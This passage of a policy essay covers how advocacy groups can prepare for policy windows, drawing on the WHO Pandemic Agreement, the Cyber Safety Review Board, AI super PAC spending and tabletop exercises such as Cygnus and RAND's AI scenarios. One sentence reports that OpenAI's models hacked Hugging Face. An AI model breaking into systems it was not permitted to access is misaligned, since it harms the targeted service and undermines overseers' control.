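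Consultation after enactment suits details that don't have to be settled in the first month. Title III of the PATRIOT Act left many of its rules to regulators and called for studies and reports, which the Congressional Research Service took as a sign that Congress expected to make adjustments. In April 2002, the Treasury issued some of these rules, including those for mutual funds, as interim rules that took effect quickly while it collected comments. Interim rules avoid delays like the one that has kept companies waiting for CIRCIA's reporting rule since 2022, but companies may spend money complying with a rule that then changes.

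### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

These safeguards only help if someone finishes the work, which can take years. In March 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, leaders of more than twenty countries called for a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Governments missed their May 2024 deadline for finishing it, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. By then, the United States was leaving the World Health Organization, which had declared the emergency over in 2023.

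The Pandemic Agreement will legally bind the countries that ratify it, but none can sign it until negotiators finish an annex on the hardest issue. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) explains that countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments first aimed to finish the annex by May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 became an international emergency. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

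In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, and who an advisory group should report to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. That month, one of the pandemic agreement's architects warned against delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In mid-November, after two more weeks of talks, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on sharing and access, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

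Some of this slowness is the careful consultation that critics of rushed law ask for. But it also means that governments are now haggling over the hardest question when few voters are watching and nobody is under much pressure to compromise. Chatham House finds that even in the adopted text, important provisions, including those on fair access and funding for preparedness, are missing or non-binding.

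An AI treaty could easily go the same way if its drafters left inspections to an annex. They could reduce the risk by writing a simple default annex that would apply until governments agreed on a better one. Governments that disliked the default would have a reason to keep negotiating. But some might refuse to sign the treaty at all, so it would be best to test the idea on friendly delegations first.

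### A review board with no members

The US Cyber Safety Review Board began work but later lost all its members. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for a board to investigate major cyber incidents, much as another federal board investigates plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, with members from government and industry. The order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but it began with a newly discovered flaw in widely used software and never reviewed SolarWinds. Its best-known report, in 2024, strongly criticised Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email accounts.

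In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources. One of those committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into US telephone networks, and it never finished the investigation.

The administration could do this with a short memo because the board had no basis in statute. In 2023, when the board had two years of goodwill left, the department asked Congress to put it in statute, but Congress didn't act. An advocate who had helped create the board would have had good reason to make that request their main project that year.

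A new policy window opened after the outages of November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the bill would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents. Anyone who had kept a record of the old board's problems could offer the sponsors specific amendments, such as fixed terms for members, a separate budget and a duty to complete investigations already under way.

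A statute protects an institution's existence better than its ability to work. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is established by statute but still lost nearly a third of its staff after January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Follow-through therefore has to include work on the yearly budget, which is dull and attracts few donors. A group that spends 400 hours getting a bill passed might set aside another 200 for the two years afterwards. On the day the bill becomes law, the group could put the deadline for each rule, the budget hearings and the expiry date of any power in one person's calendar.

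### Opponents and their money

Pushing for a law gives its opponents a reason to organise, even if the law fails. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that this happened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when AI safety groups saw a policy window and tried to do too much with it. California's failed 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, left behind a coalition of critics who now know one another and know which arguments work. Some advocates had also stressed the danger of AI-designed diseases, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested that it was limited at the time.

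Leicht thought that building government AI safety institutes would have been a better use of that window, because few people oppose a new institute. But the government has since narrowed the US institute's mission, and the review board has no members, so maintaining institutions seems to be harder than creating them.

Opponents and supporters of AI laws now both have a great deal of money behind them. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. The figures below are from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

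| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

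Anthropic gave its millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million in all on 68 congressional races. The larger figure of $250 million that also circulates includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on the fight over Bores.

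The effect of this spending is unclear. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either side backed in November also lost. But only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, so the results are weak evidence of what heavier spending could do.

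The money may matter more between elections. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), industry-backed committees want to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. A legislator may drop a bill for fear of an advertising campaign that hasn't started. Sponsors of bills to loosen AI rules could face the same threat from Public First.

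A charity can't respond with election spending, but it can prepare a bill's sponsor for opposition. Before asking anyone to introduce a bill, it should write down who would lose from it, what they are likely to say and which concession might satisfy some of them. It should then show the sponsor this list, including the objections it finds hardest to answer. Finding a second sponsor in the other party also helps, because opponents then have to attack one of their own allies.

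## Testing whether an organisation is ready

A group may have a good bill, a willing sponsor and money in the bank but not know whether anyone can approve a statement on a Sunday. It can find out by rehearsing. A funder or board member can check other claims about its readiness, mostly by phoning the group and timing its response.

### How to run a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people work through an invented emergency together. RAND's exercises for European officials have two turns, and the second changes the facts so that the first answer no longer works. A small group can run an exercise in this format in about four hours.

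1. **Scenario.** A member of staff who won't be playing writes a page about one of the events the group has chosen to prepare for, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts a water utility. Someone from outside reads it and asks awkward "what if" questions.
2. **Timed messages.** The organiser releases the news in pieces. At 9:00 a local paper reports the shutdown, at 9:40 a senator's aide asks whether AI was involved, and at 10:15 a popular post blames the wrong company. At 11:00 the second turn begins. The attackers used an open model that nobody can recall, so a power to make its developer switch it off is useless. Every message carries the word "exercise" in case somebody forwards it.
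3. **Real drafting.** Players follow the runbook, ring the expert on call, edit the actual bill and write the statement, while a former official plays the aide. "We would send some text" doesn't count until the text exists.
4. **Review.** The organiser and players compare what happened at each point with what the runbook said. The National Academies list worries about liability among the obstacles to useful reviews of this kind. In a small group, the obstacle may be that nobody wants to say the director was slow, so an outsider should lead the discussion.
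5. **Assigned fixes.** Each fix gets one person's name and a date, and the next exercise starts by checking them.

Governments often do the first four steps well and fail at the fifth.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise that simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic and included four mock meetings of the government's emergency committee. The exercise report listed 22 lessons and concluded that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. According to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete in June 2020.

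The government had created a board in 2017 to make the improvements. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary the next year, told the inquiry that he found its existence reassuring. But the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Ministers argued that this work also helped, because it gave the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

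An exercise in February 2016 on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. The department didn't complete one of them, a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak.

Cygnus did lead to a finished draft of an emergency bill. A few lawyers can write a bill, but extra capacity in care homes costs money every year. A policy group will probably also finish the documents on its list of fixes first and leave anything that needs hiring or fundraising until last.

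The US exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the real event. It ended with a rehearsal on 13–16 August 2019, about five months before the first confirmed US case of COVID-19. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, according to HuffPost. Participants found that federal plans did not adequately explain how the government would organise itself with the health department in charge. Neither that department nor the federal emergency agency fixed the problems before the pandemic began, according to *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

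Five months is a short time to reorganise a federal response, so Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus. The longer record is more worrying. GAO counted 74 biological exercises involving several federal agencies between 2009 and 2019 and found that the agencies did not routinely look at the results together to identify recurring problems.

The UK inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. Live play in Britain's next large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, ended on 30 October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, the UK government used some early findings but promised the full report only for winter 2026. A policy group has far fewer people to consult, so it could reasonably finish its report in a week.

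### What research on exercises has measured

Most studies ask participants whether they liked an exercise or learned from it. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond to mass casualties. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two looked at later behaviour and three at results. (Some studies measured several of these.)

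Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies on how to run exercises well. Ten described a single exercise, and the lessons were often the designers' own reflections. The reviewers also note that there is little research on whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies.

Exercises are a good way to find gaps, and participants usually learn something, but nobody has shown that they help a policy group change a law. The case for holding one is that it takes a morning and can reveal problems, such as a wrong phone number, that are easier to fix before a crisis.

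### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded, to launch cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

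The officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. RAND published these findings on 1 July 2026. Three weeks later, the public learned from OpenAI that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

RAND has also run exercises in which players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' priorities included a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), includes playbooks and a list of capabilities the government would need.

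These reports record participants' views, and it is too early to know whether their governments will act on them. An earlier American exercise had a better plan for follow-up. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook and then test it in a second exercise.

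Outside groups should ask to take part in government exercises. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular AI exercises that include non-profits. By taking part, a group can learn which officials would handle an incident, and those officials can learn how the group could help.

### Six measures an outsider could check

A funder could arrange these checks in advance without telling the group the date. The targets are untested suggestions.

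| Measure | How to check it | Target | How a group could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to a verified statement | Send an invented news report containing one false claim | 12 hours | Write something too vague to be wrong |
| Hours to reach a named official | Pick an aide on the relevant committee and time the reply to a genuine question | 24 hours | Steer the test to a friendly aide |
| Age of each draft | Ask when someone last reviewed it and what changed | Under 6 months | Change the date and little else |
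| Share of experts who answer a test call | Ring the whole list | Half within 2 hours | Warn the experts |
| Days to release money | Have the group pay a real invoice that needs full approval | 2 days | Use a sum too small to need approval |
| Fixes completed | Ask for evidence of each fix from the last review | The three most serious within 3 months | Finish the easy ones, or split one into five |

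The age of a draft and the number of fixes are the easiest measures to game, because the group keeps both records itself. Hallett found that British institutions had used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks. A funder can instead ask which serious problem has been open longest, and why.

Test calls are harder to fake, but their results are imprecise. If 14 of 20 experts answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 86%, so a drop to 12 in the next test may be due to chance. But if only three answer in a quiet month, the group doesn't have a working network.

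### A worked example for twelve people

Suppose a policy group has already written its bill and has twelve staff, who each work 1,600 hours a year and cost $75 an hour. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Preparation | Staff hours a year | Staff cost | Outside spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios, each with a runbook | 120 | $9,000 | – | $9,000 |
| One bill kept current | 160 | $12,000 | $10,000 for a lawyer | $22,000 |
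| Twenty experts on call | 300 | $22,500 | $20,000 in fees | $42,500 |
| Managing a cash reserve | 20 | $1,500 | – | $1,500 |
| Two exercises, with fixes | 300 | $22,500 | $4,000 for an outside organiser | $26,500 |
| Total | 900 | $67,500 | $34,000 | $101,500 |

The group also puts $100,000 into the reserve once and refills it after use. Some of the work on the bill will count towards its lobbying limit.

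The 900 hours are just under 5% of the staff's time, or a little more than half of one person's year. If a suitable window opens every three years, the group will spend about $300,000 on preparation for each one. Its board should ask whether a better chance of passing this bill is worth that much, or whether the money would do more good in the group's everyday work.

If the group has to save a quarter of the yearly cost, it could make these cuts in order:

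1. **Ten experts instead of twenty.** This saves $10,000 in fees and perhaps 100 hours, or $17,500 in all. If each expert has a 20% chance of being free in a crisis, the chance of reaching at least one falls from 99% to 89%.
2. **One scenario instead of two.** This saves 60 hours, or $4,500. Much of the remaining runbook will still work for other events.
3. **One exercise instead of two.** This saves 100 hours and $2,000, or $9,500 in all.

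Together the cuts save $31,500 and reduce the yearly cost to $70,000. They don't affect the 100 hours the group had set aside for fixes. The group should cut those hours last, since an exercise without fixes only produces another list like the one from Cygnus. The reserve costs little to manage, so cutting it would barely reduce the yearly total.

### Judging the effect after a real window

The emergency bill that came out of Cygnus shows how to judge whether preparation made a difference. The first step is to compare the prepared draft with the bill introduced in Parliament. The draft of 21 January 2020, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), opens by defining "the emergency period" and then covers the emergency registration of nurses and other health professionals. The UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill*, introduced that March, opens by defining "coronavirus"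 and then has a nearly identical heading on registration.

A reviewer can mark each clause of a draft as kept, changed, dropped or reversed. The important clauses should count for more, because legislators might copy a group's definitions and delete its penalties. Since a match alone doesn't prove influence, an unusual phrase or a copied mistake is better evidence than a standard definition.

The next step is to find what the officials wrote at the time, or to interview them. On 9 March 2020, two senior civil servants told colleagues that the flu draft had "formed the basis" of the new bill (Hammond and Sweeney (2020), in *Covid-19*). A note like this is stronger evidence than an interview two years later, when people may have forgotten or may want to be kind. If there is no note, someone from outside the group should interview officials within a few weeks, including one who opposed the proposal.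 Before mentioning the group's name, the interviewer should ask which documents the officials used.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened anyway. England's main lockdown rules of 26 March 2020 rested on a 1984 public health law, not the new Coronavirus Act, according to Sinclair, so ministers could have imposed them without the prepared bill. The Act did give the Scottish and Northern Irish governments powers to make lockdown rules and let ministers postpone local elections, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. The prepared bill deserves credit only for the powers it contained, and perhaps only for the days it saved, since the government could have written those powers from scratch.

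To judge a group's effect on an AI bill, a reviewer could look at similar states where the group did no work. If three of them passed the same reporting rule after the same incident, the group probably made little difference in the state where it worked. It also helps to write down a forecast before the window opens, including the chance that the proposal would succeed without the group.

One success or failure is still weak evidence of whether preparation works. In the earlier worked example, preparation raised the chance of passing a bill from 5% to 15%. A researcher would need about 140 windows with preparation and 140 without it to detect a difference of that size reliably. No single group will see that many, so each group should also record smaller results, such as whether an aide used its clause or a committee asked its expert to testify. A funder that supports thirty groups could collect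 these records in one format, including the windows in which a group did nothing or its proposal failed.
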